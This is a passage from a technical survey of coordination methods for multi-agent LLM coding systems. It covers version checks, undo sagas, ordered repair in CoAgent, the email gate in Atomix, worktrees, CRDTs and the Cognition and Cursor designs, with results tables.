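A refusal doesn't have to send the agent back to the beginning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, present STORM, which lets coding agents keep their context and revise. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied stale context and from those who built Silo-Bench.) STORM's agents share one folder, and every file has a version number. An agent's save is valid only if

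v_read(g) = v_now(g) for every file g that the agent has read

The rule covers the file the agent is saving and the files it only read. When a save fails, STORM returns the current text of the target file, the lines that changed and a list of other files that have gone out of date. The agent also gets a short reservation on the target file, to prevent two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's saves.

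STORM was tested on 16 Python projects whose working code had been removed, with up to four agents writing the missing parts under a manager. The scores are the average percentage of tests passed per project:

| Model | Single agent | Agents in separate copies, merged later | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |

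STORM beat separate copies with all three models, but a single agent beat STORM with two of them. STORM led with all three when Liu and colleagues pooled the tests, which gives large projects more weight. The teams were also allowed more steps. A single agent got 100, while each of up to four agents on a team got 80 per task and the manager got another 50.

STORM's agents also leave comments in the code explaining their intentions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the version check. The closest comparison is a team whose agents were only told to stay out of each other's files. It scored 65.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so instructions alone helped little.

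When the limit rose from four agents to eight, the share of reviewed write attempts that passed fell from 81.2% to 67.1%. This is only a rough measure of how often the version check failed, because it comes from the manager's reviews. The average score still rose by 3.8 points to 87.1, and the total cost rose from $292 to $429.

### What S-Bus can and cannot see

STORM can track what its agents have read because they open files through its editor, whereas S-Bus has to infer this from its agents' web requests. In Khan's example, one agent switches a shared database description from PostgreSQL to SQLite while two others write a migration script and tests for PostgreSQL. The three agents save to different records, so checking only the record being saved would find no conflict. S-Bus also checks the description they read earlier, and rejects the outdated script and tests.

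Khan tested this with four agents planning data systems in eight fields, such as healthcare and gaming. Without enforcement, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated record. With enforcement, none of 638 did. Each trial had about 15 refusals for 16 accepted saves, so agents had to retry almost as often as they succeeded. Khan did not measure whether the resulting plans were better.

The check is only as good as its list of reads. About three-quarters of the reads in Khan's coding tasks never appeared in S-Bus's traffic, mostly because the agent still had the record in its context, and the share ranged from 51% to 84% depending on the task. S-Bus therefore checks everything an agent has fetched during the session, which catches these older reads but can also refuse a save because of a record the agent no longer relies on. (One passage in the paper defines a hidden read as one with no earlier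 request in the whole session. A session log would miss those too, so that definition doesn't fit the paper's other results.)

An agent can also pass the check without reconsidering its answer. In another of Khan's tests, software detected outdated records and fetched them again but didn't make the model rewrite its answer. The versions then matched, yet all 20 trials ended as badly as they did with no protection. A retry therefore has to rerun the model's reasoning as well as update the version numbers.

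### Undoing an action that has already taken effect

When a live system doesn't allow a private copy, the alternative is to make the change immediately and reverse it if necessary. An undo action is an operation prepared for this purpose, and programmers call a chain of steps protected this way a saga. In CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, each tool that changes something has three parts:

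- Prepare: save whatever the undo action will need. Before deleting a database, the tool copies its structure and all its rows.
- Execute: make the change.
- Reverse: restore the earlier state from the saved material.

Preparation for undoing a change has to come before the change, which may destroy the information needed to undo it. For example, nobody can work out the contents of a deleted database from the command that deleted it.

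Changes must also be undone in the right order. Suppose A changes a timeout from 20 seconds to 30, and B then changes it from 30 to 40. Reversing only A's change would set the timeout back to 20 and erase B's change. The software has to undo B's change, undo A's, and then reapply B's.

Some effects outlast the undo action. Canceling a hotel booking may cost a fee, and another program may have acted on a change before it was reversed. An undo action can also fail. Emails and payments often have no undo action, so the software has to hold them back until it is safe to proceed.

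### Holding back emails and payments

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a layer of software that treats actions differently depending on whether they can be reversed:

- Reversible actions, such as a booking that can be canceled, happen immediately and come with an undo action.
- Local changes that can wait stay in a buffer until the end.
- Irreversible actions, such as emails, stay behind a gate. The agent gets a message that the email is queued and can carry on.

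Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the three bookings but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the others in reverse order and discards the email.

Atomix needs to know when the email is safe to send. It groups related actions into a transaction and gives each transaction a number e. When the agent has finished a group, the software that runs the agents seals it, and no one can add another read or action. Atomix also keeps a marker called a frontier for each resource r, which shows how far earlier work on that resource has finished. It releases the email only when

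frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that the transaction read or changed

Atomix prevents a transaction from finishing while an earlier one might still change something the later one relied on. If the earlier transaction has made such a change, Atomix cancels the later one and retries it.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a later step failed or the agent had relied on outdated information:

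| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo actions alone | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods also stopped every wrong email, but developers had to write more code for each tool. The last row shows that the gate depends on a person labeling each tool correctly.

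In other tests, Atomix did only slightly better than the best alternatives. When 30% of tool calls failed at random, it completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for restoring checkpoints and between zero and two for the other methods. In a test that combined conflicts, failures and emails, with 10% of calls failing, 84% of Atomix's runs were clean, compared with 82% for ordinary optimistic control and 81% for locking the whole workflow. These differences are small enough to be chance. Atomix reports no waiting and no refused commits in that test, but the system still cancels and retries work based on outdated reads.

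No gate can make two irreversible actions happen together. If a transaction includes an email and a bank transfer, Atomix has to release one first. If the second then fails permanently, Atomix can only record which one went through.

### How CoAgent repairs a conflict

CoAgent combines undo actions with a model's ability to judge whether a change matters. A database can only block a conflicting transaction or run it again, because it doesn't know why the transaction read something. An agent may be able to tell that a new line in a log file is irrelevant to its plan, or that a changed setting affects only one of its ten actions. CoAgent's protocol uses this ability in five steps:

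1. It gives every agent a rank when the run starts. The result must match what would have happened if the agents had run one at a time in that order.
2. It filters each read by rank. An agent sees changes made by itself and by agents ranked before it, but not by agents ranked after it.
3. It applies each write immediately, without waiting to find out whether an earlier-ranked agent will change the same thing.
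4. If an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent a notice with the new value. That agent decides whether to keep, revise or withdraw its own actions.
5. If a write arrives after one that should have followed it, CoAgent undoes the writes in the wrong place, applies the late one and then puts the others back in order.

Suppose a counter starts at 10. Agent A has rank 1 and must add one, while agent B has rank 2 and must double the counter. The correct result for that order is 22, but B acts first:

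| Step | Action | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B doubles the counter | 20 |
| 2 | A's addition arrives, and CoAgent undoes the doubling | 10 |
| 3 | CoAgent applies A's addition | 11 |
| 4 | CoAgent applies B's doubling again | 22 |

If B had set the counter to 50 instead of doubling it, CoAgent could have recorded A's addition without applying it, since the final value would be 50 anyway. An agent ranked between A and B would still read 11. Lyu and colleagues describe step 4 in two ways. In one, CoAgent repeats the doubling itself, and in the other, it notifies B, which decides whether to repeat it.

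CoAgent still makes agents wait before an irreversible action, such as sending an email. It rejects the call until every agent with an earlier rank has finished, then notifies the waiting agent that the tool is available. A late-ranked agent that needs to send an email early in its task could therefore wait a long time.

### Why notices go in only one direction

It might seem simpler to tell every agent about every change. Lyu and colleagues show that this can go on forever. Agent A has to set x to half of y (x ← y/2), and agent B has to set y to half of x (y ← x/2). Both values start at 16. In each round, both agents act on the last values they received:

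| Round | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each agent's correction prompts the other to make another, so they never finish, even though both respond properly to every notice. Running the agents one at a time, in either order, would have taken two writes, ending with x = 8 and y = 4 if A went first, or x = 4 and y = 8 if B did.

CoAgent avoids the loop by sending notices only to agents with later ranks. If A has rank 1, it sets x to 8 using the original y. B may first set y to 8 using the original x, but it then gets a notice that x is now 8 and changes y to 4. A gets no notice about y because B has a later rank. The run ends with x = 8 and y = 4, as it would have if A had finished before B started.

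### What the proof assumes about the agent

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that CoAgent's final result always matches the order chosen at the start. Once every repair is complete, each read and write counts as happening at its agent's rank, so every arrow in the precedence graph points from an earlier rank to a later one. Such a graph can't contain a cycle. The argument depends on three assumptions about the agents:

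- Each agent would do its task correctly if it ran alone from a suitable starting state. The tasks must also make sense in any order, so that every agent gets such a state.
- Agents touch shared state only through tools that declare what they read and change. They also take in each notice before acting again.
- An agent that gets a notice correctly judges whether it matters, and revises exactly the actions that depended on the old value.

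Software can enforce the tool restriction, but the restriction rules out the ordinary command line, where one command can change almost anything. CoAgent uses a separate agent to build approved tools on request. On 71 cluster-management tasks, an agent with these tools solved 63, while one with an unrestricted command line solved 45. The agent with the approved tools also took 20% less time, so the restriction doesn't have to make agents less capable. The tasks weren't designed to make agents compete, so these results provide little evidence about conflicts.

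The last assumption is the weakest because it depends on the model's judgment. Unlike a database's guarantee, CoAgent's relies on the model to work out why another transaction matters, and in practice the model sometimes got this wrong.

### Ten pairs of clashing tasks

Lyu and colleagues ran their ten pairs of clashing tasks under five methods, with 100 trials of each method. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. Speed and token use in the table are relative to running the two agents one after another:

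| Method | Speed | Tokens | Conflicts per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | Close to 1 | Not detected |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | Repaired during the run |

Uncoordinated agents had a 13% success rate. Two-phase locking and optimistic control were far more reliable but lost almost all the benefit of running in parallel. CoAgent was correct in about 95% of trials. In the five failures, the agent received the notice but wrongly decided that it didn't matter. With 100 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%.

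The Kubernetes case, in which one agent copied a bad image while another was replacing it, was one of the ten pairs:

| Method | Time | Result | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 50.2 s | Correct | Each finished without interference |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong | The copy kept the bad image |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Correct | They deadlocked at about 16 s, and B had to start again |
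| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Correct | B failed the final check and lost about 32 s of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | B got a notice and changed one setting |

Under CoAgent, A replaced the image at 15.7 seconds, and B had repaired its copy within 6.4 seconds. B kept the rest of its deployment because only the image depended on the old value. The opposite ranking should also have worked, because B's new deployment would have triggered a notice to A, which could have repaired that deployment along with the others.

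The comparison probably understates how well the older methods can work. When locking led to a deadlock, the losing agent restarted with its context cleared. The optimistic version made the agent repeat its whole task after a conflict. A system like STORM would have shown the agent what had changed and let it revise its work. Lyu and colleagues didn't test that option, so some of CoAgent's advantage may come from letting the agent keep its work rather than from the rest of the protocol.

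### A study that recommends locks

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reaches what seems to be the opposite conclusion. It recommends taking locks first when wasted model output costs more than missing an agent's contribution. The study has machine-checked proofs that its detectors find exactly the conflicts they define, and that its lock-based software prevents outdated reads. The recommendation itself rests on experiments with three small workloads:

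- Edit-review: an editor and a reviewer read the same document, then both change it.
- Plan-execute: one agent writes a plan, and another reads it and writes a result.
- Triage: one agent writes a support ticket, a second sets its priority, and a third reads both and writes a solution.

Khan ran each workload 100 times with each method, using GPT-4o. The table gives the share of sessions in which an agent committed work based on an outdated read:

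| Workload | No protection | Locks | Optimistic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-review | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan-execute | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Triage | 33% | 0% | 3% |

The remaining 3% came from agents that read a ticket and passed along a decision without writing anything. This version of optimistic control missed these cases because it checked an agent's reads only when the agent tried to write. A stricter version that also checks read-only steps would catch them.

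Khan prefers locks because the software can refuse an agent before its model starts working, whereas optimistic control discovers the conflict after the model has finished. But Khan notes that in the study's own software, the model still ran when the lock was unavailable, so locking never provided the main benefit for which Khan recommends it.

The measured costs don't support the recommendation either. On the triage workload, locks raised the cost per session from $0.0032 to $0.0052 with GPT-4o and more than doubled it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Optimistic control cost about the same as no protection.

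### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments differ most in how they treat an agent that can't get a lock. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the agent waits and then completes its work, while in Khan's, the software silently drops the action. In Khan's edit-review workload, both locks and optimistic control dropped the reviewer's change in every session, so the document avoided an outdated review only because no new review was added. Lyu and colleagues would have counted that as a failure, since they required both tasks to be complete.

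| | Lyu and colleagues | Khan |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that can't get a lock | Waits | Loses the action |
| A conflict under optimistic control | Repeats the whole task | Loses the save, or repeats one model response in a separate test |
| A successful run | Both tasks are complete and match a serial order | No agent commits work based on an outdated read |
| Repair by the agent | Tested | Not tested |

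Dropping work also helps explain why optimistic control looked almost free in Khan's main experiment. A separate test on GPT-4o-mini did repeat the model's response after each conflict, with up to 16 agents. Across 155 sessions, the extra token use closely followed a straight line:

extra tokens ≈ 0.1% + 108% × the share of attempts that failed

This adds about 11% to the token bill if 10% of attempts fail, and about 54% if half fail. Lyu and colleagues found a much higher cost because their tasks nearly always conflicted and each restart repeated an agent's entire job.

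The studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Lyu and colleagues also found that locks were somewhat faster than complete restarts when conflicts were frequent. In Khan's test with up to 16 agents, locks added almost no tokens but made the work take several times as long at the highest level of contention. Khan calculated those times from the length of individual model calls rather than measuring a live run. Locks therefore make sense when tokens matter more than time, if the software makes an agent wait before its model starts and doesn't discard the action.

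Khan also found evidence for CoAgent's central idea that many conflicts are harmless. When an agent had acted on a missing or outdated value, Khan asked the model again with the correct value and checked whether its decision changed. The decision changed in all 43 cases for the reviewer, 18 of 33 for the engineer who solved support tickets, and none of 100 for the editor. The editor's text didn't depend on what it had read, so restarting it after each conflict would have been unnecessary.

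It is much less certain how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. Khan ran the detector on 600 recorded sessions from existing multi-agent systems and found no work based on an outdated read, largely because few of those systems let agents read and change the same data. Letta does allow this. When Khan had four Letta agents add a step to one shared plan at the same time, in each of six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, as would happen if only one agent's change survived each round.

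## Can the work be divided so that agents do not collide?

Dividing the work can prevent most overwriting, but agents whose tasks depend on each other can still produce parts that don't fit together. Locks, version checks and undo actions manage agents that compete for shared state. A team can instead try to keep its agents apart from the start. It can give each agent its own files or its own copy of the project, let only one agent write, or have planners assign work to many writers and accept some errors.

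### Give each agent its own files

Many people who run several coding agents already divide the work. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 participants split their code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's outputs. One described running "three very parallel threads, which did not rely on each other".

If no two agents write to the same file, no agent can erase another's save or has to wait for a lock. But an agent can still read a file that another agent is changing, which is how the renamed function broke the program even though the two agents saved different files.

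Starting tasks in the right order prevents many of these stale reads. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, describe CAID, a system in which a manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on which before it assigns any coding. If C_t is the set of tasks that the team has finished and merged by round t, the manager can assign task v_j only when

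v_i ∈ C_t for every task v_i that v_j depends on

An agent doesn't start on code that calls utils.py until another agent has finished utils.py. If files have circular dependencies, the manager gives them all to the same agent. It also tells agents not to commit changes to certain shared files, such as those that initialize a Python package.

This ordering reduces how much work can run in parallel. If five tasks form a chain, one agent works while the others wait. The plan can also be wrong. In a small machine-learning library called minitorch, many tests depend on the file autodiff.py. In one run, the manager assigned that file to an agent and the team passed 34.3% of the tests. In another, the manager never assigned it and the team passed 8.7%, compared with 17.4% for a single agent.

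### Give each agent its own copy

Git can create several linked working folders, called worktrees, from one repository. Each agent edits the code in its own worktree, and someone merges the results later. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* that this moves conflicts from the agents' working time, when nobody notices them, to the merge, when git can report them. An agent's half-finished edits also can't break another agent's tests.

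Separate copies work best when the agents don't need to combine their results. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that search for better algorithms on independent branches. Four agents in separate worktrees finished an estimated 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as one agent would have. The estimate assumes that one agent would take the sum of the four agents' running times, so it mainly shows that the agents rarely delayed each other.

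It is harder to build a single product this way. Geng and Neubig tested CAID on two benchmarks. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce a research paper, and a language model grades it. In Commit0-Lite, they write 16 Python libraries that have to pass existing tests. CAID used two coding agents on PaperBench and four on Commit0-Lite. In the shared-folder version, the manager assigned different files to each agent and warned them not to interfere with each other, so it tests the approach of giving each agent its own files. These are the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

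| Benchmark | One agent | Shared folder, own files | Separate copies (CAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Separate copies did best on both Commit0-Lite and PaperBench. Assigning files helped on Commit0-Lite, where the files exist from the start, but not on PaperBench, where the manager must first work out from the paper what the team should build.

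Although its agents worked in parallel, CAID took 15% longer than a single agent on PaperBench, at almost twice the cost, and more than twice as long on Commit0-Lite, at over four times the cost. Geng and Neubig attribute the slowdown partly to merging and testing, which still happened one change at a time. Extra steps alone don't explain CAID's better scores, since doubling a single agent's step limit helped little and lowered Sonnet's score on PaperBench. Adding more agents didn't always help, and eight did worse than four on Commit0-Lite.

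The advantage over a single agent is also uncertain. On PaperBench it was barely significant with Sonnet (p = 0.046 in a one-sided test). The gains were much larger with MiniMax 2.5, whose score rose from 10.5% to 36.1%. But in the STORM experiments, which also used 16 Python projects, a single agent beat separate copies with all three models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### What do separate copies still share?

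Díaz and colleagues point out that worktrees isolate code but not running programs. Agents in different worktrees can still use the same databases, network ports and outside services. Suppose agent A's tests rename a column in a test database while agent B's tests are running. B's tests fail, and B may start changing code that was correct. A team can prevent this by giving each worktree its own test database and range of ports. That doesn't help when agents must share a single resource, such as a live cluster.

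Worktrees can also share permissions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls worktrees the safest default for concurrent changes. But it warns that if a user approves a shell command in one worktree and chooses "don't ask again", the approval usually applies in every worktree of that repository.

### Why can a clean merge produce broken code?

Git merges files by comparing lines of text, so if two agents change different parts of a file, it keeps both changes without checking whether they work together. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three levels of conflict. In a textual conflict, git can't combine the changes. In a build conflict, git combines them but the program doesn't compile. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but does the wrong thing.

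*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a semantic conflict. (This is a different group from the Xia and colleagues who built TraceFix.) A program reads prices from a database. Agent A speeds it up by keeping recent prices in a cache, a temporary copy, and changes the existing update function to clear a price from the cache whenever the price changes. Agent B, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once.

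| Step | Price in the database | Price in the cache | Price the program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program looks up a price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B's function lowers it | 80 | 100 | |
| The program looks it up again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

B's function doesn't clear the cache because B's copy of the code had no cache. Each change works alone, and git merges them without a conflict.

*AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merges for more than 107,000 pull requests (requests to merge a finished change) by coding agents and found textual conflicts in 27.67% of them. It did not compare this rate with the rate for human developers' pull requests.

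It is harder to tell how often clean merges fail. Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks around real functions from Django, a popular web framework. In each task, one change altered a function, and an agent unaware of the change wrote code that used it. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short, accurate description of the other change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

They also tried 417 pairs of real Django pull requests, and only one of 834 runs failed this way. But people had already reviewed those changes and probably fixed any conflicts, and the researchers had excluded pairs that git couldn't merge. Failure is very likely when one agent changes something another relies on, but these experiments don't show how often that happens before review.

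### Data that merges automatically

Some data structures can merge separate changes without reporting a conflict. All copies of a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, become identical once they have received every change, regardless of order.

For example, each copy of the shared counter that ended at 11 instead of 12 can store a separate tally of what each agent has added, rather than a single number. To merge two copies, the software takes the larger value of each agent's tally. The total is the starting value plus all the tallies.

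| | A's tally | B's tally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A's copy after A adds one | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| B's copy after B adds one | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Merged | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Neither agent has to wait, and merging the same copies twice does no harm. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) gives the general condition for copies s and s′:

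merge(s, s′) = s ⊔ s′

Here s ⊔ s′ is the smallest state that includes everything in both copies. Changes may only add to a state.

CRDTs also work for text. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had up to five agents write code in one shared document. No merge failed in 600 trials, half of which ran the agents in sequence for comparison. But a manual check of 60 trials found semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations, in roughly 5–10%. Parallel agents were 21% faster on one task and 39% slower on another, partly because they often wrote much more code.

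A text CRDT keeps both edits even when they are incompatible. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, point out that if two agents insert conflicting versions of a function's header, both versions survive and the program no longer compiles. Their system therefore adds messages and file claims to the CRDT. On one task, building a financial ledger, a language model graded the results from 0 to 1:

| Arrangement, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average score |
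|---|---|
| Two agents in separate copies | 0.456 |
| One agent | 0.544 |
| Two agents sharing a CRDT | 0.575 |
| Two agents sharing a CRDT, with claims and messages | 0.669 |

Separate copies can do better than the first row shows. When both agents had written the same file, the software kept the newer version instead of merging the two, so one agent's work could erase the other's.

CRDTs also can't enforce every rule that involves several items. If A deletes a function from utils.py while B adds a call to it in main.py, both changes survive the merge and the program breaks. The broken rule, that every called function must exist, is of the same kind as "every employee's department exists". *IPA* (2018) lists such rules among those that ordinary automatic merging can't preserve.

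A numerical limit is easier to keep if the agents can divide it, as with the split refund budget. A type of CRDT called a Bounded Counter gives each copy part of the allowance, and an agent that needs more can get some from a teammate's share. Agents then need to coordinate only when a share runs low, so most payments can go through immediately.

Choosing a single winner still requires agreement. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018) gives the example of closing an auction. Claiming a task raises the same problem. In Pugachev's system, an agent writes its name beside a task, waits 50 milliseconds and starts work if its name is still there. Pugachev describes this as provably safe, but also reports that updates take a median of 50 milliseconds to arrive. A rival's claim can therefore arrive after the check, by which time both agents may have started. (Another passage gives a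 delay of under 10 milliseconds, which would make this much rarer.)

### Let many agents advise and one write

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has argued for limiting which agents can write. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) reasons that every action involves unstated decisions. Suppose one agent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird while another builds the bird. Even if both have the full instructions, they may choose different visual styles because neither can see the other's work. Locks wouldn't help, because the agents aren't competing for a file. Yan recommends sharing as much context as possible and using a single agent to do the task in sequence.

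In April 2026, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, took a narrower position. Several agents can now contribute usefully to a task, Yan argues, as long as only one of them writes. The post offers three kinds of evidence from Cognition's own products:

- A review agent finds an average of two bugs in each of Devin's pull requests, and about 58% of them are severe.
- A coding agent can ask another model for advice. This worked well between leading models from different companies, but Cognition's smaller SWE-1.5 was too weak to know when to ask. Yan gives no success rates.
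- A manager agent can divide a large task among other Devins. Cognition had to work on getting them to communicate, because managers wrongly assumed that their helpers knew what they knew.

The review agent works best when it starts without the coding agent's context, which is an exception to Yan's earlier advice to share everything. Yan says this is because models overlook details in long contexts, and because a reviewer who hasn't seen the instructions is freer to question them. The bug count shows that a second look is useful even from a similar model, but not how many bugs both agents missed or whether one writer does better than several.

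Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, provide a more direct test. They gave agents pairs of programming requests for the same project. Complementary requests had to work through a shared interface. Contradictory requests called for clashing changes to the same code, although a careful solution could satisfy both. The table gives the share of pairs in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests:

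| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| A coordinator with both requests and a subagent for each | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents in separate copies, with messages at set points | 22% | 71% |
| Two agents in separate copies, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Agents that took turns used about as many tokens as agents that worked separately. Sending messages helped less than taking turns, partly because agents read the messages late or agreed on a design but failed to carry it out. In 53% of the complementary failures, the changes merged cleanly but used mismatched names, function inputs or data formats.

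The coordinator's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from having one agent that knows both requests, even if other agents write the code. This supports Yan's concern about scattered decisions more than it supports the single-writer rule. The benefit also depends on the model, since with three open-weight models the coordinator averaged 46% and 59%, well below the 60% and 71% for taking turns.

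Mediratta and colleagues chose pairs that would be hard to combine, so these results don't predict how often ordinary tasks fail. Even when agents took turns, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of handoffs on contradictory pairs. Access to the edit history made overwriting more common, because agents often treated the earlier edits as failed attempts at their own task.

The main drawback of a single writer is that it limits how fast the team can work. If writing takes 60% of a job and only one agent can write, Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however many advisers the team has.

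### Let planners assign work and accept some errors

Cursor turned to planners and workers after its agents failed to coordinate through a locked file. In the design that Lin describes, work moves through the team as follows:

1. A root planner takes responsibility for the whole goal and divides it into tasks. It doesn't write code.
2. If part of the project is too big, the planner creates a subplanner for it, which can create further subplanners.
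3. Each worker takes one task and completes it in its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers.
4. The worker reports its results and concerns to the planner that requested the task, and the planner decides what to do next.

Cursor used this system to build a web browser. Over a week, the system made about ten million tool calls and peaked at around 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

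An earlier version of Cursor's system included an integrator, an agent that checked and combined the workers' changes. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At 1,000 commits an hour, one integrator would have had 3.6 seconds per commit, too little for a careful review. Cursor removed the integrator and let the workers merge their own changes.

Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be correct, because under that rule a single typo could halt the whole team. Many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way, as Anthropic's compiler agents did when they all hit the same bug. Without the rule, workers could carry on and trust another agent to fix the error soon. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady, but gives no figure. Lin suggests that before a release, an agent should take a snapshot of the code and repair what is still broken.

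### When tolerance stops working

Cursor later found that a team doesn't always recover from its conflicts. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compares this system with a newer one on the job of rebuilding the SQLite database from its 835-page manual. These are the results when both used the model Grok 4.5:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
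| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Software packages created | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The old system also made 68,000 commits, about 70 times the new system's pace, so commit count is a poor measure of progress. Its conflicts kept accelerating until Cursor paused the run. The old system did better with other models, and one combination eventually passed every test, but its database engine needed 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 from the new system.

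The new system brings back some central control. Agents record design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. When a worker reports that a file has grown too large, the software blocks commits to it until another agent splits it. Several kinds of reviewer also check the work.

Cursor still lets agents break code temporarily when it serves a purpose. An agent can change central code and leave a comment explaining why. Other agents find the comment when their own code stops compiling, then update their work. All four combinations of models eventually passed the full test suite under the new system. Cursor changed so many things at once that the comparison can't show which mattered most.

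### Where do Cognition and Cursor disagree?

The two companies' systems are more alike than you would expect from their arguments. Both use managers that divide large tasks among agents with isolated workspaces, and both companies have moved away from groups of equal agents that organize themselves. Cognition runs each managed Devin in its own virtual machine, so several can write code at once. This is hard to reconcile with Yan's rule unless the rule applies only within each piece of work.

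Yan and Lin disagree about how much inconsistency to accept during the work. Yan wants each piece of work to follow one coherent set of decisions, and wants agents to fix most bugs before a person sees the code. Lin accepts clashing edits and broken code for a while if the team as a whole gets more done.

Yan also argues that large demonstrations, including Cursor's browser, have a simple way to check success that most real software lacks. The SQLite project had one too, a test suite with millions of queries and known answers, though the agents didn't know about it. Cursor's approach suits a large new project with a detailed specification, many separable parts and no users who depend on it yet. Cognition's approach suits changes to a product already in use, where a broken version would cause serious problems and the parts have to match in ways that tests don't check, such as visual style.

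Both companies sell coding agents, so they benefit when readers accept their advice. Cursor also sells Composer 2.5, the inexpensive model it used for the workers in its cheapest SQLite run. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, SpaceX recently bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion. Cursor compared its new system only with its older one, and Yan's posts include no controlled comparison between a single writer and parallel writers.

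## Does serial execution stop a bad result from spreading?

Serial execution doesn't stop a bad result from spreading. It puts the agents' changes in order but doesn't check whether they are right, so the next agent can take the lock even if the previous edit was bad.

Suppose a payment program reads its settings in milliseconds. Agent A has to set the timeout to 30 seconds but writes 30 instead of 30,000. Agent B has to set the retry delay to twice the timeout, and agent C has to set an alarm at the sum of the timeout and the retry delay.

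| Time | Lock holder | Action | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A | Sets the timeout, releases the lock | 30 |
| 10:05 | B | Reads the timeout, sets the retry delay, releases the lock | 60 |
| 10:10 | C | Reads both, sets the alarm, releases the lock | 90 |

No agent acted on a stale read or overwrote another agent's work. The precedence graph has arrows from A to B, from A to C and from B to C, so it has no cycle. The run was serial, but all three values are wrong. Version checks and fencing tokens would also have accepted every save.

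Serializability assumes that each task would produce a correct result if it ran alone. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) includes this in the definition of a transaction, which must turn one consistent state into another. Gray also expected at least one transaction in 100 to fail because of a data-entry or authorization error, even under very careful management.

### When one agent's change is withdrawn

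Suppose A notices the mistake while still working and withdraws the timeout. If B has already used it, the software must also withdraw B's retry delay, and then C's alarm. Database theorists call this a cascading abort. It can also start when the software cancels A to break a deadlock. Mohammadi and colleagues point to another cause, teams that try several plans at once with real tool calls and then discard all but one.

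The danger depends on when each task commits, which is the point after which the system guarantees to keep that task's changes. If B commits first and A then withdraws, the system can either keep a retry delay calculated from a timeout that has been withdrawn, or undo B's changes despite the guarantee. A system can avoid this by letting B commit only after A has. B's work may still be wasted, because B has to withdraw if A does.

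A stricter rule prevents the cascade by letting a task read only committed data. Databases enforce it by making readers wait until the writer has committed or withdrawn. That wait lasts milliseconds in a database, but an agent may keep its teammates waiting for half an hour. Letting agents read uncommitted data can also waste a lot of time, because if A, B and C each worked for 20 minutes, withdrawing A's change would throw away an hour of work.

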